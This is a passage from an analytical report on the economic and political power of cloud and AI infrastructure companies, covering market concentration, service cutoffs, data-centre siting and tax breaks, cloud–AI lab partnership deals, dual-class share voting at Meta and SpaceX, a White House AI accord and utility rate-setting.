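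The worldwide cloud market was below the threshold in 2025, because no firm outside the top three had more than about 4%. Even nine firms with 4% and one with 2% would add only 148 to the index, so it could not have been much above 1,558. For 2026, Synergy lists enough firms to calculate nearly the whole index. Adding Oracle and Alibaba at 4% each, SpaceX at 3%, Anthropic, CoreWeave and Salesforce at 2% each, and a dozen firms at about 1% each to the top three gives roughly 1,360. Rounding in the published shares could shift that by about 60 either way. On this measure, worldwide cloud spending is about as concentrated as a market of seven equal firms.

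That is a weaker result than critics of the industry might expect, and a cloud company is entitled to cite it. But the 1,800 threshold is a test for mergers. As the Congressional Research Service (2024) explains, the agencies presume that a merger is illegal if it leaves the index above 1,800 and raises it by more than 100. They also presume harm if the merged firm would have more than 30% of the market and the index would rise by more than 100. A company is not penalized just because its market scores above 1,800, nor does a low score permit it to treat customers badly.

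The result also depends on what counts as the market. Synergy combines basic rented computing, the software platforms on top of it, and private clouds that a supplier hosts for one customer. TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026) quotes Synergy's estimate that AI services now make up about a third of the total. A laboratory that needs fifty thousand connected AI chips next month is buying in a much smaller market than a small business that needs a website, so we can learn little about the laboratory's choices from an index of all cloud spending.

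The calculation also leaves out the ties between sellers. It treats Anthropic as an independent firm with 2%, but Anthropic rents its computing mainly from Amazon and Google, and Ramzanali points out in Issues in Science and Technology that all three of the largest cloud sellers have invested in it. If a customer leaves Amazon's platform for Anthropic's, Amazon may still earn money from the move.

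Direct evidence about prices is better than any index, but it also needs careful interpretation. IT Masters Mag reports that Google Cloud's operating profit rose from 23.7% of revenue to 36.2% in a year. That might reflect power over customers, but it might equally reflect a shortage, in which even small sellers can charge more. Google's figures also now include chips that it sells to other data-centre operators. It is more useful to compare customers who can move with customers who can't. If a cloud company gives new customers generous discounts and raises charges for old ones, the old ones are probably stuck. Legislators can ask public bodies, which are often large cloud customers, what they paid for the same service in their first and fifth years. Fees for leaving, and how seldom customers leave, are among the matters that competition authorities have examined most closely.

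### Cutting a customer off

In August 2025, the Guardian, working with the magazine +972 and the Hebrew-language site Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, the Israeli military's electronic surveillance agency, was storing recordings of huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft opened a review. On 25 September its president, Brad Smith, announced that the company had disabled certain storage and AI services for a unit within Israel's defence ministry. He said Microsoft does not supply technology for the mass surveillance of civilians, and that the review had found evidence supporting parts of the Guardian's report. Microsoft found this evidence in its own business records, without reading the customer's data. It continued its other work for Israel, including cybersecurity.

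The case is the clearest example of this power. Microsoft switched off particular services for one unit of a national military while the rest of the ministry carried on, and it did so without a court order or a regulator's instruction. By the standard of Rosenbacke and colleagues, this power has been used, and the date and a senior executive's name are on record. Journalists prompted the decision after months of protest by some Microsoft employees, so an informal forum of the kind Bovens described had some effect.

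A company could cut off a newspaper or a charity in the same way, so whether it should be able to do this alone is still an open question, even though many people will approve of what Microsoft did. The customer's main protection is its contract. A questioner can ask to see the grounds for suspension, the notice period, the time allowed to copy data out, and whether anyone outside the company can review the decision. Governments may also press a company to suspend a customer, which is the worry behind the dispute over Microsoft and the International Criminal Court.

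Microsoft's power over the unit was also limited. The Guardian reported that the unit moved its data out of Microsoft's data centre in the Netherlands within days of the first article, and that intelligence sources expected the data to go to Amazon. If so, losing Microsoft's service was an inconvenience for the unit, which was well funded and could buy from another company. A cutoff does the most harm to customers that have no warning, no copy of their data and no other provider.

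On 20 October 2025, Amazon accidentally cut off a great many customers. A fault at its data centres in northern Virginia stopped other programs from finding one of its main database services. Amazon later explained that two parts of an automated system had interfered with each other and left an address record blank. The knock-on failures took about fifteen hours to clear. Ramzanali attributes the outage to human error and lists WhatsApp, Signal, Reddit and Snapchat among the services that went down. Some people couldn't see who was at their front door or adjust their electric beds.

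The outage is evidence of customers' dependence on Amazon, which is what would give a deliberate cut-off its force. It is not an example of a company using power, because Amazon did not intend it and gained nothing from it. It is also only a rough measure of that dependence. The outage hit everyone who relied on the same region, while a deliberate suspension would normally hit one customer. On the other hand, the outage ended within a day, and customers knew that Amazon was trying to restore service, whereas a suspended firm knows that its supplier is not.

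After each outage, regulators could require banks, hospitals and public agencies to report which suppliers failed and for how long. Regulators could use these reports to trace the indirect dependence that a bank's own contracts don't cover. They should not rely on the cloud company's account alone. Ramzanali notes that when Microsoft's cloud failed later the same month, the failure affected some of the web pages where Microsoft reports outages.

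### Choosing where the demand falls

The fourth power is the choice of where to build, which affects people who may never use the company's services. When a firm chooses a site, it decides which landowners get offers, which roads carry the construction traffic and which utility has to find the electricity. OpenAI's rented data centres had a capacity of 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, which Epoch equates to the consumption of about 1.5 million average American homes. That demand would be a very small share of the national total, but it is concentrated in a few places, and a single site can change a local electricity system.

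A councillor can make a first estimate of a data centre's electricity demand from the number of chips. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so a hundred thousand of them would draw up to 70 megawatts. Epoch's rule of thumb is that a whole AI data centre needs about twice the power of its chips, because of the cooling and other equipment, which brings the total to about 140 megawatts. That would add 1% to the peak demand of a utility whose customers use 14,000 megawatts at the busiest hour of the year. It would add 20% for a rural utility with a peak of 700 megawatts, which would probably need new lines or power plants. The same data centre therefore gives the company much more power over the rural area.

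The company usually depends on others for land, planning permission and a grid connection, though a developer who builds an off-grid plant doesn't need the connection. Its bargaining power comes from being able to build elsewhere. A county that wants the tax revenue will ask for less if it knows the company is considering three other counties. So the most useful question about siting is how many other locations the company or its developer is pursuing, and how far along each one is. Companies tend to treat this as confidential, but the utility will know about connection requests in its own area, and a utility commission can ask the utility about them.

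The effects also outlast the company's original plan. The Colossus 1 site in Memphis was originally meant for training xAI's own models, but its main user is now Anthropic, a different company from the one whose intentions neighbours had spent time learning. Conditions on noise, water and power are therefore safer in a permit that binds whoever operates the site than in a promise from its first user.

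### Three errors in measuring power

1. **Counting announced capacity as built.** OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, and an internal forecast put it in the "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. Anyone who quotes the forecast as present capacity overstates it at least fivefold. The investment firm Air Street handles this well in Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026), which has separate counts for chips that are running, chips that owners are installing and chips that they have only announced. The distinction matters less for the fourth power, because a utility may start planning a power line on the strength of an announcement. An unbuilt data centre can't refuse a customer, but it can already raise somebody's electricity bill.

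2. **Using worldwide shares for a national question.** The worldwide figures include Chinese sellers that a British hospital would be unlikely to choose. In its final decision on the cloud market in July 2025, the CMA put Amazon and Microsoft at between 30% and 40% each of UK spending on basic rented computing. Even at the bottom of that range, the two firms alone contribute 900 each to the index, and any third seller takes the total over 1,800. The CMA was measuring a narrower service than Synergy does, which accounts for part of the difference. Epoch's ownership estimates have a similar gap, since they assign chips to companies and do not record which country the chips are in.

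3. **Treating size as power when customers can leave.** Amazon's cloud revenue grew by 39% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, and it still lost three points of market share, because the market as a whole grew by 55%. SpaceX, which began selling cloud services only that year, already had about 3%. New customers evidently had somewhere else to go, and a seller that wants their business has to compete for it. A customer with ten years of records and software on Amazon's systems is in a different position, and the growth of SpaceX does little for it. A company's power has to be measured customer by customer, starting with those who would find it hardest to move.

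## Where the power came from

Benn's second question was "Where did you get it from?" Most infrastructure companies got their power from a mixture of sources. Northern Virginia is the largest data-centre market in the world. JLARC's *Data Centers in Virginia* (2024), a study by the commission that evaluates state programmes for Virginia's legislature, attributes this to a strong fibre network, cheap and reliable electricity, available land, nearby customers and a state tax break. Companies found or built some of these advantages, and the state supplied others.

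For each power a company holds, it helps to ask how much of it the company earned in a market, how much a government granted, and how much came from deals and political influence.

### What the companies earned

Amazon began renting out storage and processing time in 2006, several years before Microsoft and Google sold comparable services. Early customers built their software around Amazon's systems, and their payments helped fund more data centres. Growth then lowered the cost per server, because the software that runs a data centre costs about as much to write for ten thousand servers as for a million. Microsoft and Google caught up partly by spending profits from their older businesses, office software for Microsoft and search advertising for Google.

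The companies still pay for much of their expansion this way. After the first-quarter results of 2026, Tom's Hardware put that year's planned capital spending by Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta at about $725 billion, up 77% from $410 billion in 2025. In July, Amazon's chief executive said the company would spend about $220 billion. These are worldwide plans, and Amazon's includes warehouses, so they don't measure the cost of AI data centres in any one country.

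Defenders of the industry say that private investors carried the risk and are entitled to what it produced. If demand for AI collapses, shareholders will be left with underused buildings and ageing chips. The argument is largely right for spending out of retained profits. A company's annual report shows how far it applies. The cash-flow statement gives the cash the business produced and the amount it spent on buildings and equipment. If it spent more than it produced, the company has drawn on savings, borrowed or sold shares. The notes on leases show what it has promised to pay for buildings that other investors own.

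Past profits may not have come from fair competition. In August 2024 a US federal judge ruled that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly in internet search, a ruling that Google has contested. Other people may also share the risk. JLARC warned that existing customers could end up paying if utilities build for data centres that never arrive or soon close.

### What governments granted

Governments help data-centre companies by waiving sales tax on their equipment, reducing property tax, providing public land and speeding up permits. Britain put its first "AI Growth Zone", an area with easier planning and grid access, at the Atomic Energy Authority's Culham site. In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to speed up permits for large data centres and to offer federal land for them. The sales-tax exemption is probably the most expensive form of help in the United States. According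 to News From The States, 38 states have tax incentives specifically for data centres.

Virginia has exempted data-centre equipment from sales tax since 2010. The exemption covers servers, chillers and backup generators, including replacements. A company normally has to invest $150 million and create 50 well-paid jobs, and it must sign an agreement with the state's development agency. The exemption runs until 2035, but in 2023 legislators offered to extend it to 2040 for companies investing at least $35 billion and to 2050 for those investing at least $100 billion. When JLARC reported in 2024, only Amazon's cloud business had qualified for an extension.

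For that report, economists at the University of Virginia used an input–output model, which tracks money from one business to the next. For example, a builder uses a payment to cover wages and buy steel, and the workers spend their wages in shops and restaurants. The economists started with what data-centre companies spent between fiscal years 2021 and 2023. They left out land purchases, which produce nothing new, and counted only a quarter of the spending on equipment and software, because much of what the companies buy comes from outside Virginia.

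The economists estimated that the industry supported 74,000 jobs a year. About 59,000 came from construction, so the number will fall if building slows. The data centres directly employed about 4,400 people. They also estimated that the state could have supported about 5,000 jobs by collecting the waived tax and spending it, which leaves a net 69,000.

That figure describes the whole industry, so it measures the effect of the tax break only if no data centre would have come to Virginia without it. Two newer official evaluations of the tax break itself seem to contradict each other.

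In January 2026 the Virginia Department of Taxation's *Biennial Data Center Retail Sales and Use Tax Exemption Report* (2026) reported that the state had waived $3.2 billion in tax over two years. The development agency estimated that the same data centres would produce $5.3 billion in state and local taxes over five years, or about $1.70 for every dollar waived. In November, JLARC reported that the exemption had returned 22 cents of state revenue per dollar between fiscal years 2021 and 2025, according to Potomac Local News' *Virginia data center tax break returns 22 cents per $1* (2026).

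Much of the gap comes from two choices JLARC made. It left out local taxes, which are most of what data centres pay, and it raised its estimate of how many would have come without the exemption. Earlier JLARC reports credited the exemption with 90% to 100% of the industry's activity, but the new one credits it with about half, according to Heckt's news article *JLARC*.

A short calculation shows how much this matters. Let *p* be the share of data centres that came because of the exemption, *R* the other taxes that all of them pay, and *C* the sales tax waived. The government gains *pR*, the taxes from data centres that would otherwise have gone elsewhere. It loses (1 − *p*)*C*, the sales tax it would have collected from those that would have come anyway. Here is the result using the department's figures for both years, with the state's 4.3% share of the sales tax separated from the local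 and regional share:

| Share that came because of the exemption | Effect on state revenue | Effect on local revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | gain of $1.3 billion | gain of $3.2 billion |
| 50% | loss of $0.3 billion | gain of $1.4 billion |

The state breaks even at about 58%, while local governments gain in both cases. This estimate is rough because the companies reported the underlying figures and nobody independently checked them. It also leaves out local tax breaks and the cost of new power lines. JLARC's figure of 22 cents is flawed in a different way, because it compares the revenue with all the tax waived, including tax that Virginia would never have collected. Correcting for that would reduce the state's loss but not eliminate it.

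The local gains are also uneven. JLARC calculated that a Virginia county could collect between $0.4 million and $10.8 million over five years on $150 million of computer equipment, depending on its tax rate and how quickly it writes down the equipment's value. Loudoun County, which has the most data centres, expects $1.3 billion in tax from them this year, according to *Virginia pushes back on data centers* (Sowers, 2026). Residents of other counties pay the same state taxes and may get none of that money.

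Good Jobs First, an advocacy group that tracks subsidies and wants these tax breaks ended, instead counts the tax that states waive. Its report *Cloudy With a Loss of Spending Control* (LeRoy and Tarczynska, 2025) identified ten states that each waived more than $100 million a year. Together they waived about $3.1 billion, according to Bloomberg Government's *State Losses From Data Center Tax Breaks Top $3 Billion Annually* (2025). The Atlanta Journal-Constitution points out that the group does not subtract other taxes that data centres pay. The total therefore cannot be used to tell whether any one state came out ahead.

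But the state evaluations also leave out effects on other states. If an exemption moves a data centre from Ohio to Virginia, Virginia's economists rightly count a gain, but the country as a whole has the same data centre and less tax. Good Jobs First also makes a convincing case about budget control. Texas expected its exemption to cost $130 million in 2025 and then raised the estimate to $1 billion. Georgia raised its estimate for fiscal 2026 by 664%, to $2.5 billion, according to AutoInformed. When a state sets no limit on the total, the size of the tax break depends on how much the companies buy.

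The National Taxpayers Union's *Sound Policies Not Subsidies* (2026) argues that a sales-tax exemption for data centres is ordinary treatment, not a grant, because states almost always exempt business equipment from sales tax. JLARC accepts the principle, which avoids taxing the same product at several stages. A questioner can test the paper's claim by asking whether a small firm that buys one server gets the same exemption. In Virginia, a firm must meet investment and job thresholds to qualify under this programme. The exemption has a reasonable basis in tax policy, but the state uses it to favour large projects, and the extension to 2050 is a special favour.

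Records of grants are often poor. Britain and the European Union have public databases of larger subsidies. In the United States, accounting standards require state and local governments to disclose tax abatements in their financial reports, but Good Jobs First found at least 14 states that did not disclose how much tax revenue they lost to data centres, according to Fortune (2026). Virginia collects annual figures from each company that uses its data centre tax exemption. The law forbids it to publish figures that identify a company, so a legislator can find out the exemption's total cost but not how much of it went to Amazon.

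A government can usually change what it grants, at least for the future. Virginia's legislators kept the exemption in 2026 after a long budget dispute but added a tax on data centres' electricity use. The state expects the tax to raise $600 million by the end of June 2027, according to *Virginia runs $394 million ahead of revenue forecast through October* (Schmidt, 2026). That is about two-fifths of the state's share of the sales tax it waived in fiscal 2025. Changing a signed agreement is harder, and JLARC warned that withdrawing Amazon's extension could lead to a legal challenge.

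### Deals with AI laboratories

Some power comes from private contracts that outsiders rarely see. In January 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic to hand over documents about their partnerships. The result was the FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff report on three sets of deals. Microsoft had invested $13.75 billion in OpenAI, and Amazon $8 billion and Google $2.55 billion in Anthropic. FTC staff found four main ways in which the deals gave the cloud companies power:

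- **Ownership.** The investors received substantial stakes and rights to share revenue, and at least some of the companies discussed the possibility of a full takeover. Amazon and Google reportedly held shares without votes.
- **Spending commitments.** The laboratories had to spend much of the investment on the investor's own cloud. Anthropic committed at least $4 billion to Amazon and $3 billion to Google.
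- **Exclusivity.** OpenAI had agreed to use only Microsoft's cloud. At least one laboratory effectively could not release a new model itself before putting it on its partner's cloud.
- **Information.** The cloud companies could learn about a laboratory's models, methods, finances and customers, while building competing models themselves. One described its partnership as a "bridge" until its own model could compete.

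The staff called the second arrangement "circular spending". Suppose a cloud company invests $4 billion in a laboratory, which spends it all on the company's services. If those services cost 70 cents per dollar of sales to provide, the investor gets its $4 billion stake for $2.8 billion, and its cloud division also reports $4 billion in sales. This weakens the claim that investors took all the risk. One cloud company wrote internally that if the laboratory it had invested in defaulted, it could resell the capacity or use it itself. But that is true only while other customers want the capacity, and a laboratory that needed billions of dollars' worth of computing had few other ways to get it.

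The FTC staff did not say that anyone had broken the law, and apart from public sources, their evidence stops in September 2024. Some of the terms have since changed, and OpenAI now rents computing from several companies. Two commissioners issued a partly dissenting statement, and the law firm Troutman's *Cloud and Competition Policy* (2025) described the report's significance under the Trump administration as uncertain. The report's findings are still valuable because the FTC could legally compel the companies to produce documents. Outsiders without that power have to rely on press releases, stock-exchange disclosures about investments and major customers, and contracts that a court makes public.

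### Lobbying and election spending

Companies also try to influence the people who write the rules. In the United States, organisations that spend more than a minimum amount lobbying Congress or federal agencies must report their spending every quarter. Meta reported more than $24 million for 2024. Companies must list the topics they lobbied on, and often list the bills, but they don't have to disclose which side they took or which officials they met. They also report a single total for all topics, so readers can't tell how much of Meta's spending concerned data centres. Britain's register covers only the consultants a company hires, not its own staff, so government departments' lists of ministers' meetings are often more useful. The European Union's register includes estimates of what each organisation spends.

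Campaign-finance records show who pays for elections. In August 2025 investors and AI executives, including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched Leading the Future, a political fund to support candidates who favour light regulation of AI. It had more than $100 million in commitments and must report its donors to the Federal Election Commission. If a donor is a non-profit group, however, the records may list only the group and not the people who financed it.

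Some utilities help to choose their own regulators. Arizona elects its utility commissioners. In 2014 the parent of the state's largest utility, Arizona Public Service, gave $10.7 million to groups, some of which campaigned in that year's commission election. The company refused for years to confirm this, and admitted it only in 2019, after a commissioner had subpoenaed it. In Virginia the legislature elects the commissioners, and Dominion Energy, which serves most of the state's data centres, has long been among the largest corporate donors to legislators.

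A utility's influence over government can become corruption, as it did in Ohio. The utility company FirstEnergy admitted in 2021 to paying a group controlled by Larry Householder, the speaker of the state's House of Representatives, in return for a law that made electricity customers subsidise two nuclear plants. It also admitted paying $4.3 million to a man shortly before he became chair of the state's utility commission. A jury convicted Householder in 2023. The case did not involve data centres, but the commissions and legislatures that decide who pays for data centres' electricity are open to the same pressure.

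A donation followed by a favourable vote does not prove that the money bought the vote, because donors also support people who already agree with them. A journalist can compare the dates of donations and hearings, then ask the official whether she considered withdrawing from the case. The journalist can also search for donations by the company's executives, law firms and trade associations, as well as by the company itself.

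### What a lawful origin proves

If a company can show that it earned its profits fairly, qualified for its tax break and reported every donation, it has answered the charge that it gained its power illegitimately. Some defenders would go further and say that it owes nobody any more explanation.

The philosopher Robert Nozick gave the strongest theory behind that view in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He argued that people are entitled to what they acquired justly, whatever the resulting distribution looks like. But he made an exception for cases like a desert where every water hole but one dries up. The owner of the last one may not charge whatever he likes, even though he did nothing wrong in acquiring it, because other people now depend on him. Nozick thought such cases would be rare in a free market. A cloud company's customers may have chosen it freely in 2012 but be unable to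 leave in 2026, and records of its early success can't show whether they can leave now.

The lawful origin of a grant shows that a public body had the authority to give it, but not that anyone checks whether the public got what it paid for. Virginia's data-centre companies report their jobs and investment each year to the state's development agency, which gives them a forum in Bovens's sense. But the agency did not verify the figures in the 2026 report, and it also recruits companies to the state. Legislators could ask the state's auditors to check a sample of the claims and publish how many were wrong.

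The origin of a company's power matters most to accountability now when that power comes from political spending. A company can lawfully give money to the people who will question it, judge its answers and decide whether to impose consequences. When it does, it still answers to a forum, but the public has good reason to doubt that forum's independence. A commissioner whose campaign a utility helped fund should disclose that before the first hearing and explain why she should still decide the case.

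## Who directs the company, and for whose benefit

Benn's third question was "In whose interests do you exercise it?" Most companies would reply that they serve their shareholders. But at several of the firms behind AI, one or two shareholders can outvote all the others, so anyone asking this first has to find out who holds the votes.

### How ten votes a share work

An ordinary share carries one vote, so someone who owns 10% of a company has 10% of the votes. Some technology companies instead sell Class A shares with one vote each to the public, while their founders keep Class B shares with ten votes each.

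Suppose a company has 1,000 shares. The founder owns 100 Class B shares with ten votes each, and the public owns 900 Class A shares with one vote each. The founder owns 10% of the company but has 1,000 of the 1,900 votes, or 52.6%. In general, a founder who owns a fraction *e* of the company, all of it in ten-vote shares, has 10*e* / (1 + 9*e*) of the votes when every other share has one vote. This exceeds one half when *e* is above one eleventh, or about 9.1%, so the founder can sell nine-tenths of the company and still decide any question put to a simple majority vote.

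The founder also bears only a small part of the cost of a mistake. If the company in the example loses $100 million on a data centre that nobody wants, the founder loses $10 million and the other shareholders lose $90 million.

Defenders of this arrangement say that it lets a founder invest ten years ahead without fear of impatient shareholders, and that investors who dislike it don't have to buy the shares. The second argument is fair for people who pick their own shares, but weaker for a worker whose pension is in an index fund, which buys every large company on a list.

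### Who holds the votes

At Meta's annual meeting in May 2026, about 1,758 million Class A shares and 342 million Class B shares were represented, according to a copy of the company's filing at Boardroom Alpha, a corporate governance data firm. Those shares carried 92.19% of all Meta's votes. If every Class B share was represented, Class B has about 61% of the votes and 13.5% of the equity. Mark Zuckerberg, the founder and chief executive, owns nearly all the Class B shares.

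Elon Musk has even more control over SpaceX, which has owned the AI laboratory xAI since February 2026. Before SpaceX listed its shares in June, he held 12.3% of Class A and 93.6% of Class B, which gave him 85.1% of the votes, according to investingLive (2026). SpaceX's *S-1/A#2*, a draft of the prospectus, put his share of the votes after the listing at 82.3% if the underwriters bought all the extra stock on offer to them, which SpaceX later announced they had done.

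Class B holders elect a majority of SpaceX's board by themselves, according to the company's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Musk could therefore lose his overall majority and still choose most of the directors. Only a Class B vote can remove him, and officials who oversee public pension funds wrote in a letter reported by Fortune (2026) that "as a mathematical matter" he would have to vote against himself. SpaceX has also authorised 10 billion non-voting shares, according to the Miami Herald. Selling them would raise money and shrink Musk's share of the equity without affecting his share of the votes.

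The pension officials put Musk's stake at 42% of the equity, so he would be very powerful at SpaceX even with one vote per share. Zuckerberg's control of Meta depends much more on the extra votes his shares carry.

Alphabet, Google's parent, has shares with one vote, ten votes or no vote. Its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, have long held a majority of the votes between them, but neither holds a majority alone, so they can outvote all the other shareholders only if they vote together.

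Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle give each share one vote. No single person can decide a vote at Amazon or Microsoft. Oracle's founder, Larry Ellison, owns less than half of the company, but a very large minority stake can be enough to decide a vote. A shareholder with 40% of the shares wins whenever the holders of fewer than two-thirds of the other shares vote, even if they all vote the other way.

In Grant and Keohane's delegation model of accountability, managers answer to the people who entrusted them with power, which in a company means the shareholders. Shareholders could replace the board at Amazon and Microsoft, but at Meta and SpaceX the chief executive holds a majority of the shareholder votes.

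### What shareholders have achieved on data centres

In the United States, a shareholder who has owned enough stock for long enough can put a proposal to the annual meeting. The board usually publishes a reply, and the shareholders vote. Most proposals are requests, so the board can lawfully ignore even one that wins a majority. But directors do not like to be seen ignoring a majority, and a large minority can sometimes get them to negotiate.

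The proposals closest to this subject have failed. In May 2025, Amazon's shareholders voted down a request for a report on how the company would meet its climate commitments while its data centres grew. In December 2025, about ten weeks after Microsoft cut off the Israeli military unit, its shareholders rejected a request to assess how well it checks whether customers use its services to abuse human rights. No founder could block either proposal, so the other shareholders, including the big investment funds, must have declined to support them. As Grant and Keohane would expect, owners with a common interest in profit were slow to act for outsiders.

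At Meta, the founder's votes make a difference. Barchart reports that shareholders rejected all the proposals from outside investors at the 2026 meeting. One concerned Meta's climate commitments, which are harder to keep as its data centres use more electricity. It received 22.3% of the vote, according to corpgov's investor newsletter *Meta AGM Results*. Another, on data protection and AI chatbots, received 21.3%.

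Those numbers look like heavy defeats, but Class B had 66% of the votes present. If its holders opposed a proposal, it could not get more than 34%, even with the support of every other shareholder in the room. The table estimates how three proposals would have done under different rules:

| Proposal at Meta, 2026 | Official result | One vote a share | Class A only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate commitments | 22.3% | 55% | 66% |
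| Data protection and AI chatbots | 21.3% | 53% | 63% |
| Child safety and executive pay | 11.1% | 27% | 33% |

The estimates assume that the official percentages are shares of all votes cast, that all Class B votes were cast against, and that every share present voted. If some Class A shares abstained or could not vote, support among the rest was higher than estimated.

The Class A results are surprisingly high and need checking against the full vote counts. The year before, a proposal on online hate won just over 46% of the votes when its backers excluded Zuckerberg's, according to ICCR (2026), a coalition of religious and other investors. They considered that one of the season's best results for a human-rights proposal. Still, the estimates show how little the official result tells us about what other owners want.

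Meta could clear this up by publishing the votes of each class separately, as the Illinois state treasurer and other investors asked it to do from 2027. The treasurer argued, in a statement published by ICCR, that this would leave the company's voting rights unchanged. Meta's board opposed the request, according to Boardroom Alpha, and it failed with the rest. Other investors have asked Meta to phase out the extra votes within about seven years. By their own count, 84% of outside shareholders supported this in 2024, according to *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*, a page on the site of PRI, a responsible-investment network.

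If every Meta share carried the same number of votes, Zuckerberg would be answerable to more people, but all of them would still be shareholders. People living beside a Meta data centre would have no more say than before.

### Who gets scarce chips

A cloud company that owns part of an AI laboratory can gain both from the laboratory's payments for computing and from a rise in the laboratory's value. Suppose the company owns 15% of a laboratory, and an unrelated start-up offers $100 million to use a block of chips for a year. The laboratory offers $95 million for the same chips and expects them to add $60 million to its own value. The cloud company's share of that increase would be $9 million, so the laboratory's bid is worth $104 million to the cloud company, and the start-up loses despite offering more.

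This needn't involve bad faith, and the laboratory may well make better use of the chips. But a start-up that believes it is competing on price is mistaken and has no way to find out.

There is public evidence that at least one cloud company favours its own products. On an earnings call in January 2026, Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said that new chips went first to the company's Copilot assistants and researchers, and that cloud customers got what remained. She added that revenue from Microsoft's cloud platform would have grown by more than 40% if the platform had received all the chips installed in the previous two quarters. Microsoft told investors this to explain slower growth, so it had little reason to invent it. Her remarks are evidence that Microsoft favours its own divisions, but not that it favours laboratories it partly owns.

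SpaceX agreed to rent computing to Anthropic even though Anthropic competes with SpaceX's own laboratory, xAI. But SpaceX lost $4.27 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026), so it badly needed the income. We can't tell from the contract what SpaceX would do if its own models needed the same chips. Anthropic would then have to rely on the contract's length and termination terms, since Musk can outvote anyone at SpaceX who objects.

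The Federal Trade Commission's report on partnerships between cloud companies and AI laboratories described the incentives to favour partners, but nobody has published figures showing how often this happens. A legislator or regulator could ask a cloud company to report its average price and delivery time for the same chip in the same region for four groups: its own divisions, laboratories it partly owns, other large customers and everyone else. An auditor could check the figures without naming any customer. A consistent gap between the partly owned laboratories and the other large customers would be strong evidence of preference, provided that the contracts were of similar size and length.

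### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It is one page long. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists four layers of control that the signatories agreed to adopt:

1. internal controls that monitor models for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical threats, and keep them from hacking into other systems
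2. an internal team that checks whether those controls work and fixes problems
3. an independent external auditor
4. an independent committee of the board that receives reports from the team and the auditor.

All four layers are about how AI models behave, and none covers where a company builds, how much electricity or water it uses, what it charges cloud customers or how it divides its chips. The closest they come to infrastructure is the promise to stop models from hacking into other systems, which might include a power company's.

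Much of the industry has also not signed the accord. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the lunch where the others agreed to it, but neither company signed (Stan, 2026, *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*). Oracle hasn't signed either. All three companies joined a separate, also non-binding, White House pledge in March to cover their data centres' electricity costs (The Decoder, *Tech giants make non-binding White House pledge*).

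Gold (2026) first reported, in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge*, that the idea for the accord came from Zuckerberg. Stan reported that Zuckerberg also circulated the draft and that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gathered support for it. Both accounts rely on unnamed sources. Politico confirmed the story, and Meta declined its request for comment. Although companies often help write rules and know things that officials do not, this accord sets no penalties, and its main author seems to have been one of the people it is meant to restrain.

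After a meeting on 3 December, the White House announced that the companies had agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026, and that they "will aim to" have a board committee review compliance by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By the standard of Rosenbacke and colleagues, the signatories have now supplied dates but have yet to name the person at each company who decides, give a number that outsiders can measure, or show that anyone can stop a model's release.

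Trump called the accord "morally binding", but *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), a note by the law firm Baker Botts, confirms that it has no formal enforcement mechanism. That leaves a few indirect ways to enforce it.

The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers. It has cut back on enforcement over what AI products can do but still pursues false claims about them, according to Holland & Knight's *A Look At The FTC's Current Approach To AI Regulation*. The agency could argue that a company deceived consumers by advertising an independent audit that never took place. It would have a harder case against a company that missed a date it had set only as a goal.

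Shareholders who lose money because a company lied about its controls may be able to sue. At SpaceX they would have to use private arbitration instead, without class actions or juries, the Miami Herald reports.

The board committee could order changes, and Baker Botts expects it to enforce them. However, American stock exchanges broadly define an "independent" director as one with no job at the company and no significant business ties to it, so a director can qualify and still owe the seat to a founder's votes. At Meta and SpaceX, committee members would be overseeing the founder who can decline to re-elect them. Congress could remove that weakness by requiring the auditor to report to a regulator. The signatories conceded only that it might make sense to put the commitments into law "over time".

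Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden, called self-regulation by big technology companies "a proven failure" in ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026). It is too early to call the accord a failure. By February 2027, a journalist will be able to ask each signatory for its auditor's name, the date the committee met and one thing the company changed as a result.

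### Do profit-seeking owners serve customers well?

Defenders of these companies can accept nearly all of this and still say that the companies serve their customers well. An owner who wants to get rich has to sell something that people want to buy. Zuckerberg and Musk have most of their wealth in their companies, so they lose more than anyone else if customers leave. SpaceX's contract with Anthropic supports the argument, because Musk chose a rival's money over more chips for his own laboratory, and Anthropic's customers benefited. A public body might have taken longer to make the same decision.

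The argument is good wherever customers can leave. A record of a cloud company repeatedly giving scarce chips to a laboratory it partly owns, when outsiders had offered more for them, would count against it. So would worse service or higher prices for customers who can't move while those who can move get better terms, or profits that come from costs paid by people who are not customers.

The votes at Meta are weaker evidence. They suggest that the company may not be doing what most of its other owners want, but those owners could be wrong about what is good for its users. Household electricity bills are better evidence, because a company that gets others to pay for its power line makes more money without serving its customers any better.

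## Electricity: who pays and which regulator decides

A data centre can raise other people's electricity bills. The local utility builds a power plant or line to serve the site, and the utility commission lets the utility charge its customers for the cost. Most of the argument about data centres and bills is over how much of that cost each group of customers should pay.

### How a commission sets prices

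A shareholder-owned utility usually needs the commission's approval to change its prices. It applies in a proceeding called a rate case, which works roughly like this:

1. The utility adds up a year's running costs, such as fuel, wages, repairs and taxes.
2. It adds the year's depreciation, which is the slice of the original cost of its plants and lines that customers repay each year.
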